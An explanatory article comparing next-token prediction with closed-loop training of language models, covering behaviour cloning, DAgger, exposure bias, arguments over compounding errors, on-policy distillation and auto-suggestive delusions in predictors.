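# Next-token prediction and closed-loop control: which one teaches a system to plan?

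## What is the difference between learning to predict text and learning to act?

In next-token prediction, a machine-learning system works through text that people have already written, and training raises the probability it gives to whatever comes next. In closed-loop control, the system acts, its action affects the situation it faces next, and training adjusts it according to the results. Developers train large language models, the programs behind chat assistants, with a long period of prediction followed by training through action. Researchers disagree about how much each method contributes to planning, meaning choosing a step because of what it makes possible later.

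### Predicting and acting

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) uses an example vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so the output is 32,000 numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. If the training text contains "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", training raises the probability of "jumps" after "The quick brown fox", then the probability of "over" after "The quick brown fox jumps". The penalty at each step, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true token. It is 0.69 if the model gave "jumps" a probability of 0.5, 0.11 if it gave 0.9, and zero if it gave 1.

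During training, a language model always reads the true earlier tokens and never its own guesses, which researchers call teacher forcing. If the text says "fox jumps" and the model's best guess after "fox" was "sleeps", the next input still contains "jumps". When somebody uses the model, there is no true continuation to read, so each output is fed back in as input. This is autoregressive generation. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) distinguish the two because people call both "next-token prediction", and they can fail in different ways.

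A model trained only to predict text continues whatever document it is given. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompted Llama 3.1 405B Base, which had no training beyond prediction, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, moved on to the governor of Florida, and ended with calendar trivia about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, whose further training included human preferences, answered in two sentences and stopped.

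In the theory of acting, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A trajectory is the sequence of situations and actions in one run. A reward is a number that scores a step or a result, and the return is the total reward over the run. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) explains that a language model fits the definition of a policy, where the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token.

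A system can also learn a policy by prediction alone. In behaviour cloning, it learns to predict an expert's recorded actions. This is useful when nobody can write down the rule, such as how firmly to grasp a wet cup, an example from *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes the initial training of language models as behaviour cloning too, with the people who wrote the text as the experts. Learning to predict and learning to act can therefore both produce a policy, and the difference lies in what the training averages over.

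### The two objectives

Han, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *General Reasoning Requires Learning to Reason from the Get-go*, write both objectives in one notation. Slightly simplified, the objective for prediction is

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\sum_t \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\Big]$$

and the objective for acting is

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big]$$

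Here θ stands for the network's parameters (its adjustable numbers), D for the body of text, x for one sequence, r for the reward at each step, and 𝔼 for an average over sequences. In the objective for prediction, θ appears only inside the brackets, because the text stays the same when the model changes. In the objective for acting, θ also appears under the averaging sign, because the policy π produces the sequences being averaged, so changing the parameters changes the data.

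OpenAI's *Intro to Policy Optimization*, a teaching text on reinforcement learning (training by reward), warns against treating the loss used to train a policy like an ordinary loss, though it looks like one. It is a valid guide only at the current parameters and on data from the current policy. Repeatedly minimizing it on one batch of runs can push it as low as it will go while the policy gets worse.

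The update rules for next-token prediction and reinforcement learning look more alike than their objectives do. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the policy's probability for each action and the environment's probability for each response. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out of the gradient because they don't depend on the policy's parameters, θ. This leaves the sum of the gradients of log π for the actions in the trajectory, which the simplest form of reinforcement learning multiplies by the trajectory's return. Next-token training uses the same sum with no multiplier. One can therefore read prediction as the case in which somebody else produces all the trajectories and every one counts as equally good.

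### A fork in a corridor

Moving from predicting text to acting changes both where the training sequences come from and how much each one counts. The change in source matters even if the weighting stays the same, as a small example shows.

When a learner trained on recordings acts on its own, it can reach situations the recordings don't contain. Suppose an expert walks down a forked corridor a thousand times and always turns left. A learner trained on those recordings by behaviour cloning turns left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1. Its average loss at the fork is 0.11, which more training would lower. But no recording shows the inside of the right-hand corridor, so the loss is the same whether the learner would always turn back there or never would. When the learner walks by itself, it enters that corridor in one run out of ten, and what it does there depends on how its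 training in other places happens to generalise.

Now pay a reward of 1 for reaching the exit, which lies to the left, and let a walker who went right still reach it by turning back. The expected return is 0.9 + 0.1q. Training on return can raise this number by making right turns rarer or by teaching the learner to turn back, and its own trial runs provide evidence on both. Cloning can only make right turns rarer. (Trial runs have a weakness of their own. As the learner improves at the fork it enters the right-hand corridor less often, so the evidence about that corridor dries up.)

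*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes the general problem. Ordinary imitation minimizes the learner's average error over the situations the expert meets, but the relevant error is its average over the situations the learner meets. The two sets of situations diverge as one mistake leads to the next. The paper's algorithm, DAgger, lets the learner act and asks the expert what he would have done in each situation it reached. The method needs no reward, and it closes the loop because the learner's own mistakes determine what it trains on next.

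### Four grades of training

Training methods range from learning on a fixed set of text to learning in an environment that responds to the model's actions. Most fit into one of four grades, ordered by how much the model's own output affects its training data.

1. Prediction on a fixed corpus. The first training of a language model belongs here, and so does supervised fine-tuning, which applies the same loss to a smaller and better set of examples. Han and colleagues call most internet text passive data, because it tends to hold the results of people's reasoning without the reasoning, as the record of a Go game holds the moves but not the reasons for them.
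2. Prediction conditioned on the outcome. Each record carries a note of how it ended, say a chess game with the result in front of the moves. The model learns which moves go with which results. A user can then put "White wins" at the front and ask for White's moves. Nothing that the model outputs changes the records.
3. The model's own text, with a score at the end. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) sets out a common version: the model receives a question with a known answer and writes a response, a fixed program checks it, and training raises the average score.
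4. An environment that answers each action. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a text adventure as its example. The agent types "go south", and the game replies that it is in front of a garden. The reply reveals only part of the game's hidden state, and the next choice depends on where the last one led.

Training a model on scores for the text it writes falls awkwardly between predicting text and acting. Zhang and colleagues treat the whole response as a single action, so there is one step and no loop. *Diversity or Precision?* treats each token as an action, which creates a loop because every token the model writes becomes part of what it reads next. But that loop contains only the model's own tokens. If the model writes a false line in a proof, it will read that line again, and training on the final score can teach it to go back and correct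 the mistake. While writing, though, it gets no feedback from outside, such as finding that a door is locked or that a search returns nothing. The score does come from outside, but only after the response is finished.

When a model interacts with an environment, Zhang and colleagues divide its actions into two kinds. Some only produce text and don't change the environment. Others, such as calling a search engine or moving north, retrieve new information or change the environment's state, and the environment's response may be uncertain.

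Training on a fixed corpus is open-loop, even if the corpus includes outcomes, because the model's outputs don't change the data. Training is closed-loop when the model's own text is scored or when it acts in a live environment, because its outputs then affect what it learns from. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), a paper on automated driving, makes a similar distinction between cloning recorded actions and training a policy so that the situations its actions lead to match those in the recordings.

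Control engineers use "open loop" in a related but different sense, to describe how a controller operates. A toaster on a timer runs open-loop because it never measures the bread, while a thermostat runs closed-loop. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) uses the engineers' sense when it notes how hard it is for a human expert to supply "open-loop controls", meaning commands whose effects the expert can't correct for. A system can be closed-loop in one sense and open-loop in the other. An engineer would call a chatbot in conversation closed-loop, since its replies affect what the user types and it reads what the user types, even though all its training may have been open-loop.

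### Planning, latent planning and learned optimization

Whether a step counts as planning depends on the reason for it. A learner trained to copy recorded routes turns left at a fork because the recordings went left, while a walker with a map turns left because the exit is there. An observer can't tell them apart until somebody moves the exit. The walker uses look-ahead, which means working out later steps, or their results, before choosing the present one.

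A language model might plan without writing anything down. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) contrasts written-out reasoning, whose steps anyone can inspect, with latent planning, which happens entirely in the network's activations (the numbers its layers compute). Latent planning is hard to detect. One common test trains a small classifier to predict a model's future words from its activations, and counts success as a sign of planning. Hanna and Ameisen object in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) that a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on would pass this test without planning.

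Under a causal definition of planning, a model must represent some later word, and that representation must cause it both to produce the word (forward planning) and to produce a lead-up that fits the word (backward planning). Given the opening "Someone who handles financial records is", a model that writes "an" because it already represents "accountant" meets both conditions. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may well represent "Austin" as early as "Texas" and need that representation to produce the name later, but "is" would most likely have come next anyway, so there is no backward planning.

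Learned optimization is a stronger claim than latent planning. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective the system itself represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything, so it isn't an optimizer, though the person who searched through possible designs for it was. Training is an optimizer in this sense because it searches through parameter settings, and it might produce a network that runs a search of its own, which the paper calls a mesa-optimizer. The model that writes "an" with "accountant" already represented has planned, but it could have done so without searching among alternatives, so evidence of latent planning isn't evidence of learned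 optimization.

Hubinger and colleagues conjecture that varied tasks favour learned optimization, in which the trained network itself searches for solutions. They reason that training has to divide its tuning among all situations, while such a network can search for what works in the current one. They support this with a toy model and an analogy to evolution, and they had mainly reinforcement learning in mind.

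### Three questions that people run together

Arguments about whether a predictor can plan often slide between three questions.

A model that can predict the right next step at every point along the right path may still fail to carry out a plan, because small errors add up and take it off that path.

A predictor's beliefs can become wrong when it starts to act. For example, a predictor trained on hospital records will have learned that a strong drug usually goes with a grave illness. If it then chooses the strong drug itself and treats that choice as one more entry in the records, it will infer that the patient is gravely ill, though nothing about the patient has changed.

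Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that next-token training sometimes doesn't teach look-ahead. Teacher forcing gives the model the earlier part of the right answer, and on some path-finding tasks the model can fit most of the rest from that part without working out where the path leads.

The main reason to keep the questions separate is that the problems need different repairs. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that a program around the model that checks for errors and backtracks may help if the model has learned a good plan but makes mistakes carrying it out. No such program can extract a plan that the model never learned. It may not help the hospital model either, since a checker built on the same false premise can find nothing wrong with any step of a treatment for grave illness.

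## Do errors build up when a model reads its own output?

Training exposes a language model only to correct earlier tokens, but during use the model reads its own output. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. They worry that one mistake makes the next more likely, until the output becomes incoherent.

### A small error rate over a long answer

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of picking a wrong token at each step. A 200-token answer then has about an 87% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). Halving the error rate only delays the problem, because a 400-token answer would then have about the same chance of an error.

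LeCun (2024), then Meta's chief AI scientist, used this argument in a Harvard lecture to claim that autoregressive language models "are doomed". PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that he repeated the claim at New York University in September 2025.

Multiplying per-token probabilities is valid only if errors are independent. A model that gets 99 of every 100 answers entirely right and the other one wrong at every token has a per-token error rate of 0.01, but its chance of getting an answer entirely right is 0.99 at any length. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) notes that LeCun himself has called independence a strong assumption. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that the assumption fails for transformers, the networks behind current language models, because they use all their earlier output when producing each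 token.

The argument also needs a definition of a wrong token. If a token is wrong whenever it differs from a reference answer, then a model that writes "Paris is the capital of France" where the reference has "The capital of France is Paris" makes an error at the first word. LeCun avoids this problem by counting only tokens that take the answer outside the set of correct ones. Such tokens are much rarer than departures from any particular text, and the training loss doesn't measure how often they occur.

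Finally, the calculation assumes that a model never recovers. A model that reasons in writing can correct a wrong result a few lines later. A commenter under the forum post *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* points out that the probability of error can therefore fall as the text gets longer. If a model goes wrong with probability 0.01 per token and recovers with probability 0.1 per token, the share of time it spends in error settles at one eleventh as it keeps writing. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts LeCun's algebra and treats it as an empirical question whether a mathematical model with recoverable errors fits real systems better.

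Errors can also compound faster than in LeCun's formula. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches a case in which every earlier error slightly raises the chance of a new one. If each earlier step adds one per cent of its own error probability, the error rate at step 100 is 2.7 times the rate at step 1. The paper presents this as an intuition and doesn't fit it to data.

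### What one mistake can cost an imitator

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out the worst case in 2010 for behaviour cloning. Suppose that the learner disagrees with the expert with average probability ε in the situations the expert meets, and that each of T steps costs between 0 and 1. Start the two side by side. Until they first disagree they are in the same situations, so the training error applies, and the probability that they disagree anywhere in the run is at most Tε. After a disagreement the training error guarantees nothing, and the learner might pay the full cost at every step. The expected extra cost is therefore at most Tε times T:

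$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

Here J is the expected total cost of a run, π* is the expert, and π̂ is the learner. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the learner leaves the expert's path in at most one run in ten, and the bound on the extra cost is 10 out of a possible 100.

Ross and colleagues cite an example from sequence prediction, due to Kääriäinen, in which the cost does grow this way. His formula fits a model that continues the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 by flipping the last digit, and that forgets to flip it one time in a thousand. If it reads the true digit before each guess, it makes 0.1 mistakes in 100 digits on average. If it reads its own output, one slip puts every later digit out of step until a second slip happens to put it right, and 4.7 digits in 100 differ from the true sequence. For 200 digits the figure is 17.7, almost four times as many. (Somebody who wanted only an alternating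 sequence would find one fault in it and not dozens, which matters when the output is prose.)

DAgger, in which the expert labels the situations that the learner itself reaches, can remove one factor of T. Let ε now be the learner's error in its own situations, and let u be the most extra cost that one wrong step can cause if the expert takes over right after it. The total extra cost is then at most uTε. With the same numbers and u = 3, that is 0.3 instead of 10. But if a wrong step leads into a ditch that even the expert can't get out of, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before.

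The comparison makes DAgger look somewhat better than it should, because the two values of ε measure different things. DAgger works in rounds. The expert drives first, and a learner trains on the recordings. The learner then drives while the expert labels the situations the learner meets, and the next learner trains on everything collected so far. DAgger's ε is roughly the error of the best single policy on all the collected data, including awkward positions that a good driver never gets into, and a small network may find that data harder to fit. The method still beat earlier approaches at a racing game and at Super Mario Bros. In the Mario experiment the expert was a planning program, so human fatigue did not limit the labeling.

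### When copying is enough

For years the T² bound made plain copying look like a poor choice for long tasks, though people kept using it, often with success. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, explain part of the discrepancy. They analyse behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, the same loss that next-token training uses. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, the learner's shortfall in total reward is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

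$$\frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where R is the most reward a run can yield, |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses among, and n is the number of recorded runs. The length of a run doesn't appear. With a million candidate policies, 10,000 recordings, R = 1 and δ = 0.05, the shortfall is at most 0.014, whether a run lasts ten steps or ten thousand.

The logarithmic loss summed over a run is the negative logarithm of the probability the learner assigns to all the actions in that run, so training fits whole runs. The chance that the learner and the expert disagree anywhere in a run then falls in proportion to 1/n, however long the run is. This chance is the same whether the learner or the expert chooses the actions, because they act identically until they first disagree. The bound on disagreement in the expert's runs therefore applies unchanged to the learner's runs.

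The older bound still holds, but the per-step error rate ε that goes into it falls as runs get longer, because longer recordings contain more steps to learn from. A learner that fails in one run in ten errs about once in 1,000 steps if runs last 100 steps, and about once in 10,000 if they last 1,000. If every step can earn a reward of 1, so that R equals T, the shortfall grows in proportion to T, as it does for DAgger in favourable cases.

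This result holds only if the learner can represent the expert's policy and uses the same parameters at every step, as a transformer does. Using a separate policy for each step brings back another factor of T. The expert must also be deterministic, and people who write text are not. When the expert's choices vary, the shortfall shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, and the number of recordings needed can grow with T² if every step carries reward. Asking the expert further questions doesn't remove that difficulty in general.

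Foster and colleagues also construct a two-step task in which DAgger easily outperforms copying for a reason unrelated to length. The expert's first move is too intricate to copy without a great many recordings, but any mistake in it is easy to correct at the second step, so DAgger can learn the correction instead of the intricate move.

Their experiments mostly support the theory. In runs of 50 to 500 steps, the learner's performance gap with the expert didn't grow with length on a simulated walking figure or on the Atari game Beamrider. It did grow for a small transformer that had to close a string of brackets in the right order, which they attribute to the longer task needing a more complex expert. In every experiment the learner had the same architecture as the expert, so it could represent the expert's policy. That can't be guaranteed for a model that learns from human writing.

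### Scheduled sampling, and two attempts to measure the damage

Language researchers tried to fix exposure bias well before anyone had measured it carefully. In 2015 Samy Bengio and colleagues proposed scheduled sampling, which randomly chooses at each position during training whether the model reads the true previous token or its own prediction. The share of predictions rises as training goes on, but the target is still the next token of the recorded text.

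That same year, Ferenc Huszár objected that scheduled sampling is inconsistent, meaning that it can teach the wrong distribution even with unlimited data. Suppose the data contain only AA and BB, equally often. If the model reads its own first token half the time during training, it will sometimes read A when the record is BB, and the target will still be B. It learns to follow A with A only three quarters of the time, so it sometimes produces AB, which never occurs in the data. DAgger avoids this because an expert supplies the token that should follow A. Scheduled sampling has no expert, so it takes the target from the record even when the model has read a different first token.

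In 2016, Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and colleagues published a method that lets the model write a whole sequence, then uses reinforcement learning to train it on a score for the result. Others trained a second network to tell generated text from real text. By 2019, several comparisons had found these methods no better than teacher forcing at open-ended writing, and sometimes worse.

Those results led He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, to ask how large the problem was. They point out that teacher forcing minimizes a distance between the true distribution of text and the distribution the model generates. A model that reached the minimum would have no exposure bias, so any harm must come from an imperfect fit.

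One experiment used a 16-layer transformer trained on Wikipedia articles. The model continued prefixes (the text so far) that were either real text or its own output. If errors accumulate, the continuations of real text should be better, and the gap should widen as the prefix grows. For prefixes of 20 to 60 tokens, the ratio of the quality score after real text to the score after the model's own text was between 0.998 and 1.008, depending on the quality measure, with little sign of a trend. Longer prefixes gave similar results. Human raters, scoring from 0 to 5, gave 3.61 after 60 real tokens and 3.59 after 60 generated ones.

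When the model was given a prefix of real words in scrambled order, one quality score fell by 6 to 10 per cent, but the drop shrank as the model generated more text. He et al. call this self-recovery and suggest that it may prevent errors from accumulating.

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, came to the opposite conclusion. They treated teacher forcing as behaviour cloning and applied the bounds from imitation learning to text. Under these bounds, an error of ε per token adds up to Tε over T tokens if errors don't compound, and to T²ε in the worst case. They gave the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2 20,000 prompts of 50 tokens and let it extend each to as many as 512 tokens. A copy of GPT-2 with extra training on Wikipedia stood in for the true distribution, and the error at each step was the gap between the two models' predictions. The total error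 grew nearly quadratically with length. It exceeded the no-compounding level by 61 per cent when the model always took the most probable token, by 39 per cent when it sampled tokens according to their probabilities, and by 25 per cent when it sampled from a slightly flattened distribution.

"Nearly quadratic" describes the shape of the curve but gives little indication of its height. At lengths of several hundred tokens, the worst case would be several hundred times the no-compounding level. In the paper's comparison of ways to choose tokens, the highest total was about 1.7 times the no-compounding level, from a search that keeps the five most probable partial texts at each step.

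The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. A second measure used by He and colleagues, very similar to that of Arora and colleagues, compares the model's next-token error after its own text with its error after real text. The error was 0 to 3 per cent higher after the model's own text, whereas Arora and colleagues, in the later paper, found it 39 per cent higher with random sampling. Length probably accounts for much of the difference. Arora and colleagues find that the excess grows roughly in proportion to length, so 39 per cent at about 500 tokens would be about 6 per cent at 80, which is near the lengths He and colleagues tested. The later paper also uses a measure that heavily penalizes rare large errors, and its stand-in for the truth is a model whose output GPT-2 had not been trained on.

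The most striking failures in the later paper come from always choosing the most probable token, which made GPT-2 repeat one sentence about a naval blockade over and over. Exposure bias may not be the only cause. People don't always write the most probable next word, so even a perfect model of English might produce odd text if it always did.

Whether a model recovers from errors also depends on what counts as recovery. In He and colleagues' test, the transformer returned to fluent prose after scrambled words. A story that reads well but no longer follows its earlier events can pass that test, just as an alternating sequence that is out of step still alternates.

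### Long answers with one right result

Both papers used open-ended writing, where many continuations are acceptable, to test models that are tiny by current standards. Later models do struggle with long, exact tasks. The 2025 paper *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* reports that accuracy on repetitive tasks with a single right answer collapses somewhere between 10 and 300 items, though the models can read 100,000 tokens or more. It fits this collapse with a model in which errors influence each other across the whole output and accumulate faster than in proportion to length.

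That pattern may have a cause other than exposure bias. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) proposes that models fail to pick out the right token among many similar ones. Its formula matches the error rates of DeepSeek and Gemini models on several tasks, including some where the prompt spells out the algorithm. If this explanation is right, length would hurt accuracy even when all of a model's earlier output was correct. There is also evidence against steady compounding. *Beyond Exponential Decay* notes that taking the most common of several answers improves accuracy on reasoning problems, which would be hard to explain if every long answer lost accuracy in the same way.

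Audio gives clearer evidence. Della Libera, Subakan and Ravanelli (2025), in *Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic Tokens*, trained models to turn noisy speech into clean speech, using sound represented as tokens. They counted the words that a program transcribed differently from the model's output and from the clean recording. With one type of token, the error rate was 18 per cent when the model read the true earlier tokens and 37.5 per cent when it read its own. After five final rounds of training without teacher forcing, the second figure fell to 24 per cent. With another type of token, the corresponding rates were 27, 56 and 32 per cent. Part of the gap would exist for any model, because the true earlier tokens carry information about the clean recording. The part that the extra training removed is better evidence of exposure bias. These models predict several tokens in parallel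 at each moment, so the chance that at least one is wrong is higher than in text, and there is only one clean recording to match.

The theory of Foster and colleagues fits continuous control, such as steering or balancing, least well. A copied steering angle never exactly matches the expert's, so a learner with a fixed steering rule disagrees with the expert at every step, and a guarantee based on how rarely they disagree gives no useful limit on the error. The error depends on whether small differences shrink or grow. A deviation that grows by 5 per cent per step is about 130 times as large after 100 steps. Copying worked on the simulated walker that Foster and colleagues tested, but they expect the instabilities others report to arise in practice, and they name control theory as a direction for further work.

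### A teacher that follows the student

Work on language models in 2025 and 2026 often returns to DAgger's idea, with a large model in place of the human expert. In distillation, a small student model learns from a larger teacher. The ordinary method trains the student on text the teacher wrote, which leaves it with exposure bias, and *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) derives the same quadratic worst case for it. In on-policy distillation the student writes the text, and the teacher supplies its own next-token probabilities at every point the student reached. *Stable On-Policy Distillation through Adaptive Target Reformulation* (2026) gives the loss as

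$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_S}\Big[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_T(\cdot \mid y_{<t}) \,\|\, P_S(\cdot \mid y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

with the prompt left out. Here y is a text the student wrote, y₍<t₎ is the part before token t, P_S and P_T are the probabilities of the student and the teacher, and D_KL measures how far apart they are. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) traces the method back to Ross and colleagues and to scheduled sampling. It avoids Huszár's objection: when the student has written A, the teacher's targets are for what should follow A.

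*DistillLens* (2026) found that on-policy methods score better than training on fixed text but usually train more slowly, because the student has to generate its own training data. A weak student also writes poor text at first. *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (2026) describes efforts to correct for that noise and proposes a method that needs no student text. Many on-policy methods swap the two distributions inside D_KL, which penalizes the student for writing text to which the teacher assigns low probability. But *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains that this hardly penalizes the student for ignoring good answers it never tries.

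A student model without a larger teacher can act as its own teacher by reading a reference solution while it grades its attempts. *CV-OPD* (2026) warns that the solution can then leak into the training targets, so the student learns to justify a known answer instead of finding one. For agents that act over many turns, the explicit aim is to recover from their own errors, and *DASH-OPD* (2026) describes exposure bias as a limit on that ability.

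### Recovery and planning

A system learns to recover from its own mistakes largely through closed-loop practice, because the situations that require recovery arise in its own runs. Recorded text does contain other people's corrections, and He and colleagues' model learned from fixed text alone how to return to fluent English. Returning to a route is harder to learn this way, because recordings of people who never took the wrong turn may not show the way back.

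Failure to finish is weak evidence that the learner had no plan. A walker who has a 99% chance of choosing correctly at each of 100 forks, and can't turn back, completes the route only about 37% of the time, even if he knows the whole route. Putting him back on the path after every mistake and watching what he does next can show whether he lacked a plan or only made occasional errors.

*Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) ran a similar test on models that are now old. They got the last digit of a long result wrong when they wrote the whole number themselves, but were more accurate and more confident when given the correct earlier digits. Part of the failure therefore came from the models' own earlier digits, though the paper suggests that they may also have taken their wrong digits as a sign that more should follow. An improvement in this test is weaker evidence than a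 lack of one, since correct earlier steps can give away the next one.

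## Why does a good predictor draw false conclusions from its own actions?

A predictor trained on hospital records may choose a strong drug and then infer from its own choice that the patient is seriously ill. Researchers call this error an auto-suggestive delusion. The doctors in the records had examined their patients, so their prescriptions were evidence of the illness. The predictor has not examined the patient, but it treats its own prescription as the same kind of evidence. Unlike exposure bias, this error would remain even in a model that fitted its data exactly.

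### The prize and the frog

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains the error with a game. A prize is in one of two boxes, with equal probability, and a frog is in the other. An expert knows where the prize is and opens that box. A model then learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what he found, but not what he knew beforehand.

Half the records say "box 1, prize" and the other half "box 2, prize", so none contains a frog. The model's predictions of the expert are correct. It gives each box a probability of 1/2, and once the expert has opened box 1, it gives the prize a probability of 1. When the model itself plays, it picks a box at random. If it picks box 1, it adds that choice to its input as though the expert had made it, and again gives the prize a probability of 1. The correct probability is 1/2, because a random pick carries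 no information about where the prize is.

Write θ for the prize's location, a for the action and o for what the player finds. If the model counts its action as evidence, its belief about θ after one round is

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

and if it treats the action as an intervention, the belief is

$$P(\theta \mid do(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

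The sign ∝ means that the results need rescaling to add up to 1. The do-operator, written do(a), marks an action chosen without regard to θ. It removes the term P(a | θ), the probability that an expert who knew θ would have taken action a. When the expert acts, that term is good evidence, since he opens box 1 only if the prize is there. A random pick is equally likely wherever the prize is, so the term should drop out.

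The first formula does even worse if box 1 holds the frog. An expert would never open box 1 when the prize is in box 2, and box 1 can't hold the frog if the prize is in it, so both locations get a probability of zero and the formula gives no answer. The second formula correctly puts the prize in box 2.

The records alone aren't enough to determine which formula is right. If a conjuror waited for the player to choose and then slipped the prize into the chosen box, his games would produce exactly the same records, but the player's choice would determine where the prize is, and a probability of 1 would be correct. Ortega and colleagues stress that nobody can work out the effect of an intervention without knowing which event causes which. Control engineers avoid the problem almost by accident. They don't assign probabilities to the controller's own actions, so their formulas never contain the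 term that causes it.

### How the error feeds itself

Over many rounds, the model's false conclusions affect its later choices. For example, one of five slot machines pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert knows which machine is best and plays it 60 per cent of the time, and each of the others 10 per cent. A model trained on the expert's games initially assigns each machine a 0.20 probability of being the best.

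Suppose the model plays machine 3 and wins nothing. If it counts its own choice as evidence, the probability it gives to machine 3 being the best rises from 0.20 to 0.33. The choice multiplies the odds in favour of machine 3 against any other machine by six (0.6 divided by 0.1) and the loss divides them by three, so the odds double. If the model instead treats its choice as an intervention, the probability falls to 0.08.

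Ortega and colleagues ran each rule three times for 20 rounds. Under the rule that counted actions as evidence, one run played machine 3 in 19 rounds, though it won only five times and machine 3 was not the best. Another run settled on a different wrong machine, and the third found the right one. All three runs of the corrected rule tried several machines and then mostly played the best. Six short runs are only an illustration, but the arithmetic of the odds shows why two of them kept playing the wrong machine.

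The corrected rule amounts to Thompson sampling, a method for choosing under uncertainty. The player draws one hypothesis about the hidden factor at random, weighted by the hypotheses' current probabilities. He then acts as the expert would if that hypothesis were true, and updates his probabilities only on the results of his action. Because he sometimes draws an unlikely hypothesis, he keeps exploring until the results rule it out.

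Under broad conditions, this rule converges to the expert's policy, including its faults. A perfect imitator of the slot-machine expert would spend 40 per cent of its plays on the wrong machines. Asking a model for the actions that accompany a desired outcome doesn't avoid the delusion either, because stating the outcome provides no evidence about θ.

### Training with a second error signal

A trained network outputs probabilities for the next symbol that already include the evidence from the expert's actions. It has no separate term P(a | θ) to delete, so the training has to change.

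Ortega and colleagues propose a scheme that needs an expert available during training. At the start of each game, a program draws θ and shows it to the expert but not to the learner. The learner gives a probability for each action and draws one of them. The expert then states what he would have done, and training raises the probability the learner gives to that action. Ortega and colleagues call this counterfactual teaching because the game continues from the learner's action, not the expert's. The learner also forecasts what will happen and is trained on the actual outcome, which is factual teaching.

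In the prize game, when the learner opened box 1, it would find a frog about half the time, so its forecast would settle at 1/2. It chose every action in its training histories without knowing θ, so training never rewards it for treating those actions as evidence about θ.

The scheme closely resembles DAgger, but it addresses the bias caused by a hidden factor, which persists no matter how large the learner is or how much data it has. DAgger's advantage over plain copying, by contrast, shrinks as the learner gets better at predicting the expert.

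Recordings can't replace the expert. Suppose the learner opens box 1 in a game where the recorded expert opened box 2. The recording doesn't show what was in box 1. Recordings in which the expert opened box 1 first don't help either, because the prize was in box 1 in all of them. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues described learning a corrected policy from recordings alone as an open problem that would need assumptions about the hidden factor.

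Conversation adds a difficulty because any word might come from the user or the model, and only the user's words are evidence. Ortega and colleagues recommend treating the same word as a different symbol depending on who produced it. A history of three yes-or-no symbols can take 8 forms, but it can take 64 if each symbol can be either observed or self-produced, and the network has to learn the right response to each.

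The delusion shrinks as the context reveals more about the hidden factor, θ. Suppose a note on the table names the box that holds the prize and is right 99 times in 100. The model copies the expert's habits, so it opens the named box 99 times in 100. It predicts a prize every time and gets one in about 98 games out of 100, so the gap between forecast and result falls from 50 percentage points to 2. If the context reveals θ completely, conditioning on an action and intervening give the same forecast.

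### Fifteen switches

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) tests a remedy that works without an expert, training the model further on its own plays. The paper argues that the model's actions in its own games don't depend on the hidden factor θ, so the records of those games show what its actions really lead to. This method requires running the environment and recording the results, but not knowing θ.

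The test was a simulated padlock with 15 switches, which opens when every switch matches a secret code. The switches start in random positions, and the player flips one per turn. Ten positions of the code are the same in every game, and the other five change from game to game. The recorded experts knew the whole code and needed at most 15 flips. A small transformer trained on their games could learn the ten fixed positions but could not know the other five. It could also learn that the lock opens once the player finishes flipping, which was true in the experts' games.

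Douglas and colleagues measured delusion as the KL divergence between the model's probability that the lock had opened and the true probability. For comparison, a forecaster who is certain of an event that has a one-in-four chance scores 1.386. After training on expert games, the model scored 1.3863. They then let it play, labelled its games as successes or failures, and trained it on them, and its score fell to 0.1773.

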